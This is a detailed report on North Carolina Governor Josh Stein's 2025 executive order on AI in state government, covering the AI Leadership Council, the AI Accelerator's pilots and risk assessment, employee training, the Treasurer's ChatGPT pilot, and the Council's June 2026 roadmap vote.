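# North Carolina's 2025 Executive Order on AI: The AI Leadership Council and the AI Accelerator

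## What Governor Stein ordered in September 2025

On 2 September 2025, Josh Stein, the Democratic governor of North Carolina, signed Executive Order 24 on artificial intelligence (AI) in state government. The North Carolina Governor's Office published it as *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence That Benefits All North Carolinians* (2025). The order created an advisory body, the AI Leadership Council, and an operating programme, the AI Accelerator. It also told the departments under Stein's control to form AI teams and propose uses for AI, and called for training to help the public understand AI and recognise fraud that uses it.

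### State government and AI before the order

The Accelerator is part of the North Carolina Department of Information Technology (NCDIT), the executive branch's central technology department. Under its governing statute, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Department of Information Technology*, NCDIT sets technical and security standards, approves agencies' technology projects and budgets, and can require agencies to report on their systems. It also runs the technology functions of several departments, including Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services. Its head is both Secretary of Information Technology and State Chief Information Officer, and serves at the governor's pleasure. Teena Piccione, a former Google executive, took the post in early 2025.

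North Carolina's governor controls only part of the executive branch. Voters elect ten of its officers, according to the state's *Executive Branch* page: the governor, the lieutenant governor, the secretary of state, the treasurer, the auditor, and the heads of the departments of Agriculture, Insurance, Justice, Labor and Public Instruction. Together they form the Council of State (Orth 2006, *Council of State*), which is unrelated to the AI Leadership Council. The governor appoints the heads of the remaining departments, known as the Cabinet agencies, and these secretaries answer to the governor. The treasurer answers to the voters instead and may belong to the other party, as the current treasurer, Republican Brad Briner, does.

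When Stein took office in January 2025, agencies already had rules on AI from NCDIT's August 2024 *North Carolina State Government Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which is built on seven principles. Humans must oversee all development and use of AI. Agencies must give plain-language notice to people a system may affect and explain what part automation plays in decisions about them. They must test systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards, make privacy the default, and control for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must also audit their own safeguards, and they should give staff the training and guidance to use AI well.

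The Responsible Use Framework adds two requirements. Each agency must keep an inventory of its AI tools, recording who uses them and for what, and update it at least once a year. It must also assess risk with a method from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), before a system goes live and for as long as it runs. The NIST method has four functions: govern (assign responsibility for risk), map (identify the context and what could go wrong), measure, and manage. The Framework does not cover basic AI inside common commercial products, such as predictive text in a word processor. It also creates no right that a person could enforce in court against the state.

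As written, the Framework covers more of state government than Stein's order does. It uses the statutory definition of "state agency", which includes the departments of separately elected officials as well as the Cabinet. But legislators narrowed NCDIT's authority in 2025. The General Assembly's *Department of Information Technology*, as amended, now exempts the State Auditor, the Department of State Treasurer, the State Board of Elections and the State Highway Patrol from NCDIT's governing article, though each may opt into the department's programmes in writing. Because the Framework relies on powers in that article, those four bodies probably no longer have to follow it.

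On 25 April 2025 NCDIT (2025) announced I-Sah Hsieh as its first AI governance and policy executive, a full-time role. He came from SAS, a North Carolina analytics software company, where he last worked in AI governance and data ethics. Government Technology's *North Carolina Hires Its First AI Governance and Policy Exec* had reported in March that he would start on the 31st and oversee AI governance for both NCDIT and other state agencies. When he arrived, Piccione had just replaced the previous chief information officer, and the state's first chief privacy officer, Cherie Givens, had stepped down in February.

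### What the order sets up, and why

Under the order, the governor appoints the Council's members, who recommend AI strategy, policy and training but cannot direct agencies. The Accelerator's staff review agencies' proposals, pilot some of them, and write the state's rules for AI governance. Each Cabinet agency must form an Agency AI Oversight Team of at least four people to lead its AI work. It must also propose to the Accelerator specific uses of AI that could improve efficiency, services or decisions.

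The rest of the order covers AI literacy for the general public. The Council recommends a strategy, and the Accelerator then works with other bodies to produce training that residents can follow. Topics include how AI works, how to spot AI-related fraud, scams and misinformation, and how to use AI ethically and safely. The partners include the Department of Justice and the Department of Public Instruction, whose heads are elected separately, so the programme depends partly on officials Stein cannot direct.

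Stein gave his reasons in thirteen recitals, the "whereas" clauses at the start of the order. Several are about better public services, economic growth, and the state's standing as a place for business and research. In the two that concern rights, he treats responsible deployment as essential to protecting civil liberties in government decisions and affirms that civil rights, privacy and security are "paramount" as AI spreads through schools, health care and daily life.

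Another recital covers energy and water. Nobody knows how much of either AI systems will need, and the recital describes the difficulty of keeping supplies adequate without unfairly raising costs for ratepayers or leaving residents to pay for unused infrastructure. A local cause for concern was Amazon's planned $10 billion AI campus in Richmond County. The North Carolina Governor's Office's *Governor Stein Announces Executive Order on AI* (2025) celebrated the project and, in the same paragraph, warned of significant new demands on the state's energy grid.

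The order's operative sections require the Accelerator to write a governance framework that addresses civil liberties. The Accelerator must also publish an inventory of high-risk use cases. The high-risk category must include uses of sensitive data and uses in fields such as law enforcement and health care. On energy and water, the Council only has to provide input to a separate body, the North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force. Stein set no conditions on building data centres or on what utilities may charge to serve them.

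### Legal force

The Office of State Human Resources' *Executive Orders* describes North Carolina's executive orders as directions from the governor to the executive branch, which each later governor may continue or rescind. They are not laws. Stein cited Article III of the state constitution and several statutes as his authority. One of them, the General Assembly's *Policy-making authority and administrative powers of Governor; delegation* (1973), makes the governor responsible for forming and administering the executive branch's policies. The General Assembly's provision of the same title (1971) gives the governor the same responsibility "subject to the Constitution and laws of this State". Stein also cited the statute that allows NCDIT to run an innovation centre to develop and demonstrate technology, which gives the Accelerator some separate legal basis.

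In 1990, the state Attorney General's office took a narrower view of the governor's power over departments than these provisions might suggest on their own. Governor Jim Martin had extended an ethics order to board members appointed by other elected officers, and seven of those officers asked whether their appointees had to comply. The office answered no, in an opinion that Ezel reproduces as *NC AG Advisory Opinion (1990-12-07)* (1990). It reasoned that a governor may set rules for people he can remove from office, but that an order binding anyone else is a law of general application, which only the General Assembly can make. The opinion is old and advisory, and it dealt with financial disclosure, not technology, but it shows the kind of challenge a governor would invite by giving AI orders to the Treasurer or the Commissioner of Agriculture.

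Stein's order requires only Cabinet agencies to form teams and submit use cases. It encourages other state agencies to submit use cases but does not require them to. The order sets no penalty for a Cabinet agency that falls behind, so enforcement depends on the governor's authority over the department heads he appoints.

The order imposes no new duties on private companies, including those that sell AI products to North Carolina consumers or use AI to screen job applicants there. But a company that works with the state on AI may have to accept the data-protection and intellectual-property terms that the Accelerator is to develop and enforce.

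The order also appropriates no money. The General Assembly decides spending, and on the day Stein signed the order he was still calling on legislators to pass a full budget, according to the North Carolina Governor's Office's *Governor Stein Provides His First NC Strong Update* (2025). NCDIT must staff both the Accelerator and the Council, and Council members receive only travel and subsistence expenses.

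The order took effect immediately and runs until 31 December 2028 unless a governor rescinds it earlier. The Council ends on the same date unless the governor extends it. Stein's four-year term, which began in January 2025, also closes then, so the winner of the 2028 election will have to decide whether to continue the order and the Council. The order allows the Accelerator to keep operating after the order expires or is repealed, and NCDIT, which exists by statute, would still have its ordinary powers. The North Carolina Governor's Office's *Executive Orders* lists no later order up to No. 31, which Stein issued for a winter storm in January 2026, with a title that mentions amending Order 24.

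### Deadlines

The order has few fixed dates. Its 180-day limit for use cases ran out on 1 March 2026, a Sunday.

| Date | Who must act | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | Each Cabinet agency | At least three AI use case proposals to the Accelerator |
| 30 June 2026 | The Council | Initial deliverables, and the first annual recommendations to the governor |
| 30 June 2026 | The Accelerator | First annual report to the governor, also published on NCDIT's website |
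| 30 June of each later year | The Council and the Accelerator | Annual recommendations and annual report |
| 31 December 2028 | The governor | Expiry of the order and the Council, unless he extends them |

Stein set no deadline for much of the order's safety work. Agencies have no date by which they must form their oversight teams, and the Accelerator has none for finishing its governance framework and risk assessment or publishing the inventory of high-risk uses. The public training also has no deadline. An agency could therefore complete its three proposals, its only task with a deadline, before the state had decided how to judge their risks.

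### How people received it

Stein presented the order at a press conference that also covered jobs, public schools and disaster preparedness. In the official announcement, he spoke of AI's "extraordinary opportunities and real risks". Piccione promised swift technological change and high standards of privacy and security. Her Council co-chair, Commerce Secretary Lee Lilley, talked about economic growth and preparing workers for new jobs.

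Most of the coverage repeated this material. BizFayetteville's *NC establishes AI Council; Announces AI Accelerator* (2025) reprinted the governor's release two days later. In the conservative North State Journal, Dillon's *Stein issues AI executive order* consisted largely of quotations from the officials. In the trade press, Government Technology's *North Carolina Governor Creates AI Council, State Accelerator* also covered other states' advisory councils and concerns about data centres. Some outlets, including the student-run Elon News Network, repeated the release's mistaken claim that the order puts oversight teams in "each state agency". The order requires them only in Cabinet agencies.

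Jobs were the only subject journalists pressed on. A reporter for the television station ABC11 asked Stein whether AI could cost state workers their positions. Dowding (2025) reported in *Gov. Stein details 'NC Strong' plan with investments in AI, education* that the governor did not rule out effects on jobs but said "we are nowhere near that at this point". Piccione compared AI to a computer, a tool that helps workers do their jobs. Stan Ahalt, a data science dean at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and a member of the Council, told Elon News Network in October that he shared the concern about technology replacing workers. He expected the Council to focus on reducing the workload in understaffed offices. The order does not back these assurances with any provision protecting state employees' jobs.

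The most favorable response came from Carolina Forward, a progressive policy group. Its *Governor Stein’s Plan for Ethical and Effective AI Governance* praised the prospect of lower administrative costs and public accountability, but conceded that the order had no specific funding estimate. It suggested that North Carolina might redirect existing resources, as New Jersey did. It also incorrectly said that the Council must release public reports. The order requires only the Accelerator's report to be published, and the Council sends its recommendations to the governor.

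Conservative media were not hostile to the order. *Stein announces creation of AI council, other initiatives at press conference*, published by Carolina Journal, the news outlet of the free-market John Locke Foundation, covered the announcement neutrally and included no critics. It also reported that Briner's office had run a 12-week pilot with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with mostly positive results. Briner, a Republican whose office the order did not cover, was thus already trying out AI independently, which may help explain why the subject did not divide the parties.

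Neither the Locke Foundation nor the ACLU of North Carolina appears to have published an objection to the order that autumn. The State Employees Association of North Carolina called AI's effect on workers "a great unknown" in April 2026, but it was responding to Briner's decision to extend AI tools throughout his agency (NC Newsline, *North Carolina Treasurer’s office expands use of AI throughout the agency*, 2026).

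## The AI Accelerator and training for state employees, 2025 to 2026

Stein's *Executive Order No. 24* (North Carolina Governor's Office, 2025) gave the Accelerator both governance and piloting work. Its staff must write the governance framework, publish the inventory of high-risk uses, standardise the state's definitions of AI and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and design a risk assessment for agencies proposing to use AI. They also arrange partnerships with companies, universities and nonprofits for pilots.

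The programme may be slightly older than the order. NCDIT's web banner *Introducing AI Accelerator*, which invited state employees to propose uses of AI, seems to have been online by August 2025, although the page has no date. NCDIT's contract for outside participants, the *State of North Carolina AI Accelerator Participation Agreement*, relies on the innovation-centre statute and does not mention the order. Stein probably took over a programme that NCDIT was already preparing and added duties to it.

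### Oversight Teams and the three proposals

The members of each Cabinet agency's Oversight Team should together have business, policy and technical expertise, including in AI, data management, privacy and cybersecurity, "to the extent practicable". NCDIT now calls the teams Agency AI Oversight Committees. In July 2026 the North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap* described their members as leaders who held several roles, with nobody in a dedicated AI oversight post.

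Each Cabinet agency was to submit three proposals by 1 March 2026, which the Accelerator was to assess for strategic fit, potential impact and risk. About three weeks before the deadline, NCDIT officials told a legislative committee that a dozen agencies had submitted proposals. Some of these agencies may have been outside the Cabinet. NCDIT does not appear to have published a later count or a breakdown by agency, so it is unclear from public sources whether every Cabinet agency submitted all three.

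### How an engagement works

An engagement begins when an agency or a state employee fills in a form describing the problem, the available data and how to measure success. NCDIT also lets vendors suggest use cases to agencies, so some proposals may start with a company promoting its product.

The Accelerator's steering team then judges the proposal on feasibility and impact, using questions that NCDIT has published. Feasibility covers whether the data are available and how sensitive they are, whether the agency has the expertise to maintain the tool, and whether a pilot can finish within 60 days. Impact covers how many people the tool would affect, whether other agencies could reuse it, and whether it fits the governor's priorities. The team also checks for a baseline, such as current costs or error rates, for measuring any improvement. NCDIT has not published weights or pass marks. One question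 concerns the ethical use of data, but none concerns what happens to a resident if the tool makes a mistake.

If the team accepts a proposal, the agency's chief information officer must give final approval. NCDIT holds a design session with the agency to settle the requirements, and NCDIT's Office of AI & Policy finds a suitable company, university or other participant. The agency provides a business contact and a technical contact and joins weekly status meetings. NCDIT expects vendors to bring existing products that they can adapt quickly. The resulting prototype tests whether the idea works and is not ready for public use.

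The agency then decides whether it wants a full system. If it does, it must put the contract out to competitive bidding, and the steering team helps it complete the procurement form with information from the engagement. NCDIT writes reports on successful engagements for the agency, the governor and legislators, and may publish those reports. It writes up failures only "to keep on record". If NCDIT follows that practice, the public will hear mainly about the successes.

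For now, agencies can use only public data that the state classes as low-risk. Those with more sensitive data must wait for Phase 2, when NCDIT's Enterprise Data Office will help them use synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). NCDIT gives no date for Phase 2. The participation agreement already permits synthetic data, and it permits more sensitive data if both sides sign an addendum, so NCDIT could expand the programme without rewriting the agreement.

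The restriction protects residents' privacy, but it also keeps pilots away from much of the state's work, including that of health and benefits agencies, which rely heavily on personal records. A prototype that performs well on public documents or synthetic cases may do poorly on the incomplete and inconsistent files of real applicants, and the agency might not find out until it has bought a full system.

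### What participants agree to

Participants work without pay. Under the agreement, the state has no obligation to buy anything from them, and they gain no preference in later bidding. The 60 days advertised on NCDIT's website are 60 business days in the contract, or about twelve weeks. The agreement lasts a year, and either side can end it with five days' notice. Participants need approval to discuss their work publicly, while the state can choose whether to publicise it.

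A company that has spent twelve weeks with an agency will still know more about the agency's data and needs than rival bidders do. The procurement documents will also include some of what the company helped the agency learn. The published terms do nothing to offset this advantage, such as requiring that an engagement's findings be shared with every bidder.

The participant owns any software or other intellectual property that its personnel create for the state. The state gets a non-transferable licence to use, copy and modify that work for its internal business. These terms are understandable when the participant is working for free, but they could cause trouble if another company wins the later contract, because the agreement does not make clear whether that company could build on the prototype. It is also unclear how much the state could keep using after a termination, when each side must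 stop using the other's developed property "except as permitted herein".

Stein had told the Accelerator to "define ownership of AI-generated outputs". The agreement mostly settles who owns the software. It has no specific rule for the text, images or analysis that the software might generate, and its main ownership clause covers only what the participant's personnel create. It would not clearly settle, for example, who owned a report that a state employee drafted with a prototype. NCDIT does not appear to have published a separate framework that settles such questions.

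### Risk assessment and the high-risk list

The most substantial governance work so far is NCDIT's *Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* (2026), a form dated 2 February 2026. NCDIT's privacy office wrote it to standardize the assessments that the Responsible Use Framework already required. Agencies describe the system's purpose and data, the alternatives they considered, their tests for bias and reliability, and whether a human is involved. They also record effects on costs and the workforce and, if known, estimated carbon emissions. The privacy office scores the answers, and the system can be approved, approved with mitigations, or rejected.

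The form rates risk in two ways, and the instructions don't cover how to combine them. The first method is based on the damage a failure could do, the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the service. A high rating on any of these makes the system high-risk. The second adds up points for how well the agency has documented its governance, data, testing and monitoring, and a high total means low risk. A well-documented system that handles medical records could therefore be high-risk under the first method and low-risk under the second. The points scale pairs high risk with "Not Approved" and low risk with "Approved", so the choice of method could decide whether the agency may use the system. The scale also appears to contain an error, because it runs to 50 points but its four sections are worth up to ten each, for a maximum of 40.

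The form arrived only four weeks before agencies' proposals were due. Stein had asked for a risk assessment for agencies to use when submitting proposals, but the form applies before deployment, much later in the process. That delay probably does little harm while pilots use only public data.

On its page about AI inventories, NCDIT refers to a linked list of applications it has identified as high-risk and says the Accelerator "will make" all high-risk use cases public. As of December 2026, neither the list nor the public inventory appears to be available online. The Council's roadmap also suggests that governance was unfinished in July. According to the Council, agencies still relied on traditional data and security frameworks that do not account for the particular problems of AI.

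### What the pilots have produced

NCDIT has published very little about the results of its pilots. In autumn 2025 Carolina Public Press (2025) reported that the Accelerator was soliciting ideas but that no tests appeared to be under way. NCDIT declined several interview requests, but a spokesperson wrote that the immediate aim was to help state employees "get back to working just a 40-hour week". The department's January review of the year, NCDIT's *2025* (2026), includes the Accelerator's launch but names no projects.

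The best evidence of progress comes from the legislative briefing that the committee's co-chairs scheduled for February 5 (Hise, Johnson and Winslow, 2026, *Meeting Notice*). According to Carolina Journal's *IT oversight meeting focuses on broadband, AI, cyber risks* (2026), some projects were already active and saving staff time through automation and digital services. The article does not identify the projects or say how much time they saved.

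In 2026, the trade publication StateScoop named the Accelerator State IT Innovation of the Year. StateScoop's award entry, *AI Accelerator*, describes the programme's purpose and its 60-day sprints. Young's announcement for NCDIT, *StateScoop 50 Awards Honor N.C. 911 Board Executive Director Pokey Harris*, adds that the programme is helping teams explore practical uses of AI. Neither mentions a completed project, so the award is better evidence of the Accelerator's reputation than of its results.

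The Accelerator's first annual report was due on 30 June 2026 and was supposed to describe the use cases each agency had deployed through the programme, with results. No such report appears to be public as of December 2026. NCDIT has also promised a list of case studies, but its page for them contains only the headings "Federal Use Cases" and "Other Government Use Cases". The total number of proposals is not public either.

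NCDIT's *Cracking the Code* describes a project at the Division of Marine Fisheries, part of the Department of Environmental Quality. The division's biological database holds more than 30 million records, some from the 1960s, and ran on old code that only a handful of people understood. The department's own team used generative AI to translate that code and rebuild important parts of the system as a web application. The time needed to convert a script fell from 120 hours to 10, and the time needed to fix a bug fell from two or three days to two or three hours. NCDIT estimates that the state saved $340,000 in consultant costs over two years, while paying $600 a year for AI licences.

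These are NCDIT's own estimates, and it does not explain how it calculated the consultant costs. Still, the project is a concrete example of AI saving work in state government, and it won a national award from the Center for Public Sector AI. NCDIT does not credit the Accelerator for the project. If the two years of savings had already passed when the department announced the award in 2026, the work began before Stein signed the order. The project also followed a different model from the Accelerator's. In-house staff who knew the system used a cheap tool, and NCDIT does not mention an outside company building a prototype.

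### Training for state employees

The order makes the Accelerator responsible for training state employees in AI, and its annual report must cover how many took part and the results. Much of the available training came from outside the Accelerator. On 1 July 2025, two months before the order, the state gave eligible employees access to LinkedIn Learning, an online library of more than 20,000 courses. The N.C. Office of State Human Resources' announcement, *North Carolina partners with LinkedIn Learning to enhance professional development* (2025), described the access as general professional development and did not mention AI, although the library has hundreds of AI courses.

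NCDIT's own training page consists mostly of material "from around the internet". The introductions to generative AI from Google and Microsoft suit beginners, but the Stanford University lectures on subjects such as reinforcement learning and deep generative models would be of little use to most office workers.

A newer programme, NCDIT's *AI Enterprise Literacy Pilot*, is closer to what employees might need day to day. NCDIT intends to give up to 10% of each eligible agency's workforce a licence for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for organisations, and to hold weekly practice sessions. Participants need approval from their manager and agency leadership, and must first take a course on responsible AI from InnovateUS, which trains public employees. According to NCDIT's *AI Enterprise Literacy Pilot FAQs*, Gemini will not replace Microsoft Copilot, which many agencies already use.

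At the February briefing, officials told legislators they were aiming for tens of thousands of generative AI certifications, along with role-specific training. No enrolment or completion figures appear to be public for any of these programmes, so it is unclear how close the state is to that target.

NCDIT announced in January 2026 that, because of the order, it had introduced an AI User Code of Conduct for state employees and a framework for evaluating vendors. The text of the Code does not appear to be public. The nearest published equivalents are a statewide policy on public AI tools such as ChatGPT and NCDIT's advice page, *State Employee Tips for Using Generative AI*.

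Under the policy, which NCDIT (2026) issued on 2 February, employees may not enter confidential state information, personal information, or any other data classed as medium- or high-risk. They need approval from their agency's chief information officer and security liaison before entering existing state code. The tips also include checking everything an AI tool produces and disclosing when it has substantially drafted their work. NCDIT revised the policy in April and publicised it in May in *New State Policy Sets Clear, Secure Standards for Employee Use* (2026).

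### The Treasurer's ChatGPT pilot

The order does not bind State Treasurer Brad Briner, but he has published far more about his office's experience with AI than the Accelerator has about its pilots. His staff tested ChatGPT for 12 weeks from March 2025 in two divisions that work with public data, one handling unclaimed property and the other monitoring local government finances. OpenAI provided the licences for free, and researchers at North Carolina Central University analysed the results. Their director, Siobahn Day Grady, later joined the AI Leadership Council.

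The NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer's Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) draws on surveys of 36 employees and interviews with some of them. Participants estimated that they saved 15 to 30 minutes a day at first and 30 to 60 minutes or more by the end of the pilot. About 85% reported a positive experience. They used ChatGPT mostly for writing, editing and summarising, and one said that comparing documents took 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes. They also found wrong facts and citations, incomplete comparisons, and weak performance on coding, mathematics and precise legal work.

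The evidence for the time savings is weak because it rests on participants' own estimates and the report describes no comparison group. One participant had not recorded how long tasks took before using AI. Managers or organisers picked the first group from employees in the two divisions, and interested staff joined later, which probably favoured people who already liked the idea. The researchers warned that the participants were not representative and that their experiences could not predict those of the whole department.

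Briner was less cautious when he extended AI tools across the department in April 2026, citing productivity gains of "up to 10%" in certain divisions and expecting the entire team to match them. NC Newsline reported that the office had bought 150 ChatGPT licences for about $51,700 a year. Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot, a tool for programmers, brought its annual bill to about $113,000, which is modest if even a small part of the estimated saving is real.

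The State Employees Association of North Carolina did not oppose the expansion, but its director, Ardis Watkins, wanted a clearer plan. She called on the office to be open with employees about AI, involve them in adopting it and commit to protecting the workforce. NCDIT's impact assessment requires agencies to consider effects on workers, but Briner's office probably does not have to complete it because the office has been exempt from NCDIT's governing article since 2025.

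## The AI Leadership Council, from appointment to its June 2026 vote

The Council first met in November 2025 and voted 16 to 1 for a draft statewide AI strategy on 9 June 2026. Hannah Drummond, who cast the vote against it, was the only member from organised labour. Stein's order had not reserved a seat for labour.

### Seats and duties

The order published by the North Carolina Governor's Office provides for 25 members, or more if the governor wishes. It describes 21 of the seats. Two are for the co-chairs, the secretaries of NCDIT and Commerce. Four are for people from the private sector with AI experience, four for higher education, and four for members of the General Assembly. There is one seat each for energy or other critical infrastructure, K–12 education, local government, consumers, a local workforce development board, the Department of Justice, and the chief scientist of the state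 budget office. The governor can fill the rest as he chooses.

Members serve two-year terms and may be reappointed, but Stein can remove any of them at any time. Those who joined in September 2025 will finish their first terms in September 2027, more than a year before the Council expires.

The Council has ten duties. It must draft the Roadmap, recommend policy and ethics frameworks, guide the Accelerator, and advise on protecting the public and critical infrastructure from AI-related risks. It must also track AI's effects on jobs and send workforce recommendations to the Department of Commerce and to the Governor's Council on Workforce and Apprenticeships. Its remaining duties are to recommend an AI literacy strategy, promote research partnerships that attract AI businesses, and advise the state's Energy Policy Task Force on AI's use of energy and water.

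### Who got the seats

On the day Stein signed the order, the North Carolina Governor's Office named 24 people to the council, including the co-chairs. One of them, Stan Ahalt, a data science dean, said the governor's operations team had approached him to gauge his interest, according to Elon News Network's *Gov. Stein signs executive order to implement AI in North Carolina government* (2025).

By November, the list in NCDIT's *North Carolina Launches AI Leadership Council to Drive Innovation* (2025) had grown to 28. The additions were Drummond, a nurse and vice president of the North Carolina AFL-CIO, the state's union federation; Todd Olson of the software company Pendo; Sarah Bacha of the online loan marketplace LendingTree; and Rick Knafelz of Bank of America. Sushma Masemore of the Department of Environmental Quality also attended the first meeting, and the Council's Roadmap lists her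 as an ex officio member. With her, the Council has 27 members and two co-chairs.

Other official counts differ slightly. NCDIT's *AI Leadership Council Members* omits Masemore and so lists 26 members plus the co-chairs. *North Carolina AI Leadership Council*, the entry in the governor's database of boards, gives 27 positions but no names, so it is unclear whether that count includes the co-chairs.

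The council has more members from technology and finance than the order's four private-sector seats. Besides Olson, Bacha and Knafelz, they include executives from SAS, IBM and the AI company Pryon, and a partner at the venture capital firm Lux Capital who used to work at Meta. Five members came from universities and the community college system. UNC-Chapel Hill's *4 Carolina faculty, staff named to NC AI Leadership Council* (2025) counted four of the original appointees as university faculty or staff, because Representative Zack Hawkins and the budget office's chief scientist, David Yokum, also work there. Tommy Sowers, whom Stein appointed from Duke, had moved to UNC-Chapel Hill by the time the Roadmap came out. The Roadmap's membership list identifies nobody from an independent college or university, although the order requires one such representative.

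Two of the four legislators, Hawkins and Senator DeAndrea Salvador, are Democrats. The other two, Senator Todd Johnson and Representative Jake Johnson, are Republicans who hold whip posts in their chambers' majorities.

Advocacy groups later criticised this mix. The Center for Progressive Reform's *North Carolina AI Roadmap Falls Short on Protections and Inclusivity* argued that most members stood to gain substantially from an AI-heavy economy. That is hard to establish from the membership list, because only about a quarter of members work in technology or finance and many of the others are public employees. The Center also wrote that the Council lacked representatives from nursing and the environmental sector, overlooking Drummond and Masemore.

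The network's complaint about environmental justice is stronger, since no Council member represents a community living with the pollution or other local effects of data centres. In *NC Data Center Network Response to NC AI Leadership Council's Strategic Roadmap*, Gans wrote that the network had asked for such communities to have a place on the Council and was told they belonged on the Energy Policy Task Force, whose seats were already full.

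### From the first questions to a draft

The Council held its first meeting at North Carolina State University. NCDIT's schedule gives the date as 4 November, while the North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) give it as 5 November. Members split into small groups to list questions that the state would have to answer within 12 to 24 months. Some groups considered how to make North Carolina a leader in government use of AI, and others considered how to make it a premier state for living and working with AI. Stein then asked the Council for a strategic roadmap and stressed bipartisan collaboration. After he spoke, the groups presented their questions.

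The groups on government wanted to learn from large organisations that already had AI programmes and to train employees beyond basic AI literacy. They also discussed how much risk the state should tolerate. The groups on living and working with AI were more worried, and raised job losses, scams, misuse of personal data and the possibility that AI would leave people more isolated. They saw libraries and mental health services as part of the response.

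The January meeting was held online, and the public could listen but not take part, according to the North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Piccione briefed members on a December 2025 federal executive order meant to make states' approaches to AI more uniform. States with conflicting policies could lose federal money, including broadband grants. The Council's work did not conflict with the order at that point, but members working on governance spent part of the afternoon discussing how to fit their recommendations within it.

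Four subcommittees did most of the drafting: Talent and Workforce; Governance and Safety; Transformation and Innovation; and Tech, Data and Infrastructure. They began with breakout discussions in January. The infrastructure group, for instance, considered state-owned or state-controlled AI systems to reduce reliance on vendors, and areas where power and water supplies could support new data centres. Staff asked the subcommittees to refine their recommendations in March, assign each one an owner and a timeline, and present them to the full Council in April.

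Each subcommittee met online for 90 minutes in March and again in May. NCDIT's *AI Leadership Council* page gives the meeting schedule but has no agendas or minutes for these eight sessions, so there is no public account of who took part or of the twelve hours in which members worked out much of the strategy.

Piccione, one of the Council's co-chairs, announced on 19 March 2026 that she was leaving state government to return to the private sector, according to the North Carolina Governor's Office's *Governor Stein Thanks Secretary Piccione for Her Service to North Carolina* (2026). Nate Denny succeeded her as NCDIT secretary on 6 April and also became co-chair, because the order gives that seat to the department's secretary. He had led the state's broadband expansion for three years as a deputy secretary at the department. The Senate confirmed him on 13 May, according to NCDIT's *North Carolina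 Senate Confirms Nate Denny as Secretary* (2026). The change does not seem to have delayed the Council, which held its April and June meetings as planned.

According to the North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for its online meeting on 23 April, members wanted residents to be able to appeal to a human when an AI system made a decision about them. They also said the officials responsible for AI in each agency would need real authority, and discussed whether agencies could still do essential work by hand if a system failed. Some members worried that employers using AI in hiring would exclude qualified candidates. The Council agreed to present its work under three headings, Protect, Prepare and Transform, which the Roadmap kept.

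### Public input

The order requires the Council's annual recommendation to incorporate input from "public listening sessions, stakeholder engagement, or other community feedback mechanisms", so the Council could skip listening sessions if it consulted people in some other way. The Roadmap seems to have served as the recommendation for 2026.

Neither NCDIT's schedule nor the minutes of the four full meetings list a listening session. In their letter introducing the Roadmap, the co-chairs credit collaboration with stakeholders from government, the private sector, education and labour, but NCDIT's *Governor Stein Announces AI Strategic Roadmap* (2026) describes those stakeholders as having worked together on the Council. The outside contributors the Council thanks by name are state officials, a university technology chief and graduate students who gathered background material.

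The stakeholder engagement requirement would add almost nothing if the Council's own membership satisfied it, as the Council could argue, since Stein had already asked for members who represented the people AI would affect. NC WARN complained in *Tell Governor Stein* (2026), a notice for a press conference criticising the Roadmap, that the process had left out the voices of many North Carolinians.

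### The debate on 9 June

NCDIT scheduled three hours for the June meeting in Raleigh. Members took an hour and 42 minutes to review the entire draft and vote on it. The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day summarise the debate mostly without naming speakers, so it is unclear which points Drummond raised.

The discussion began with jobs, including the question of how the state could discourage layoffs without hindering businesses. In response, someone said residents should still have a say in the AI technologies used. Chris Brittingham, an NCDIT policy analyst, said the Council would later work out a policy that suited both residents and businesses, with input from business and labour. Members therefore voted on the goal before settling how to achieve it. The published recommendation calls for workers to have input as AI enters the workplace, but does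 not explain how they would get it.

Members also discussed letting local governments lead the measurement of the resources that data centres use. Brittingham agreed that local governments should be among those mainly responsible for that work. Denny said that they were already leading research on data centres in their areas and that the state would support their decisions. Several local governments had imposed moratoriums on data centres by then. The members did not address what the state should do if one county's decision affected power supplies or bills elsewhere.

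Members wanted pupils to learn about AI without more screen time or a completely new curriculum. They changed the draft to emphasise "developmentally appropriate" teaching, the only specific change of wording in the minutes. Asked whether the draft favoured younger workers, Sofya Diktas, who manages AI products and governance at NCDIT, replied that the goals on re-employment and credentials covered the whole workforce.

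Many members thought the timelines were too slow. They worried that recommendations with several owners would stall, and said businesses and universities had already started many of the tasks and could finish them in 2026. The Council agreed to speed up the timelines, but after the vote Denny said staff could make only non-substantive changes to wording and formatting before publication. The June draft does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether staff moved any deadlines to earlier dates.

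### The vote

Denny called for a vote, and 16 members supported the draft. Only three of them, Olson, Bacha and Phaedra Boinodiris of IBM, came from technology and finance companies. The Council's other four executives and investors were absent. Most of the remaining votes came from public officials and academics, which weakens the claim that industry pushed the Roadmap through. Angel Hsu, an environmental policy professor, left the meeting before the vote. The co-chairs are not on the list of voters, although the North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) assigned the vote to "All Council Members" and the order counts them as members.

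The minutes record no reason for Drummond's opposition. She gave her reasons publicly in July, when her union held a press conference about the Roadmap. According to National Nurses United's *North Carolina's 'A.I. Strategic Roadmap' falls short* (2026), she said the recommendations fell far short of their goals and called on lawmakers to pass "common sense guardrails on A.I." Cardinal & Pine's *Nurse* reported that she thought the recommendations did too little to protect workers. She also said employers were forcing nurses to use untested AI in patient care. These statements are good evidence of her objections, but she made them six weeks after the vote, and they may not match what she told the Council.

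The order requires a "two-thirds majority vote" for recommendations and deliverables without specifying two-thirds of what. The answer would change the result:

| Basis for two-thirds | Votes needed | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 votes cast | 12 | 94% | Passes |
| 27 listed members | 18 | 59% | Fails |
| 29 people, including the co-chairs | 20 | 55% | Fails |

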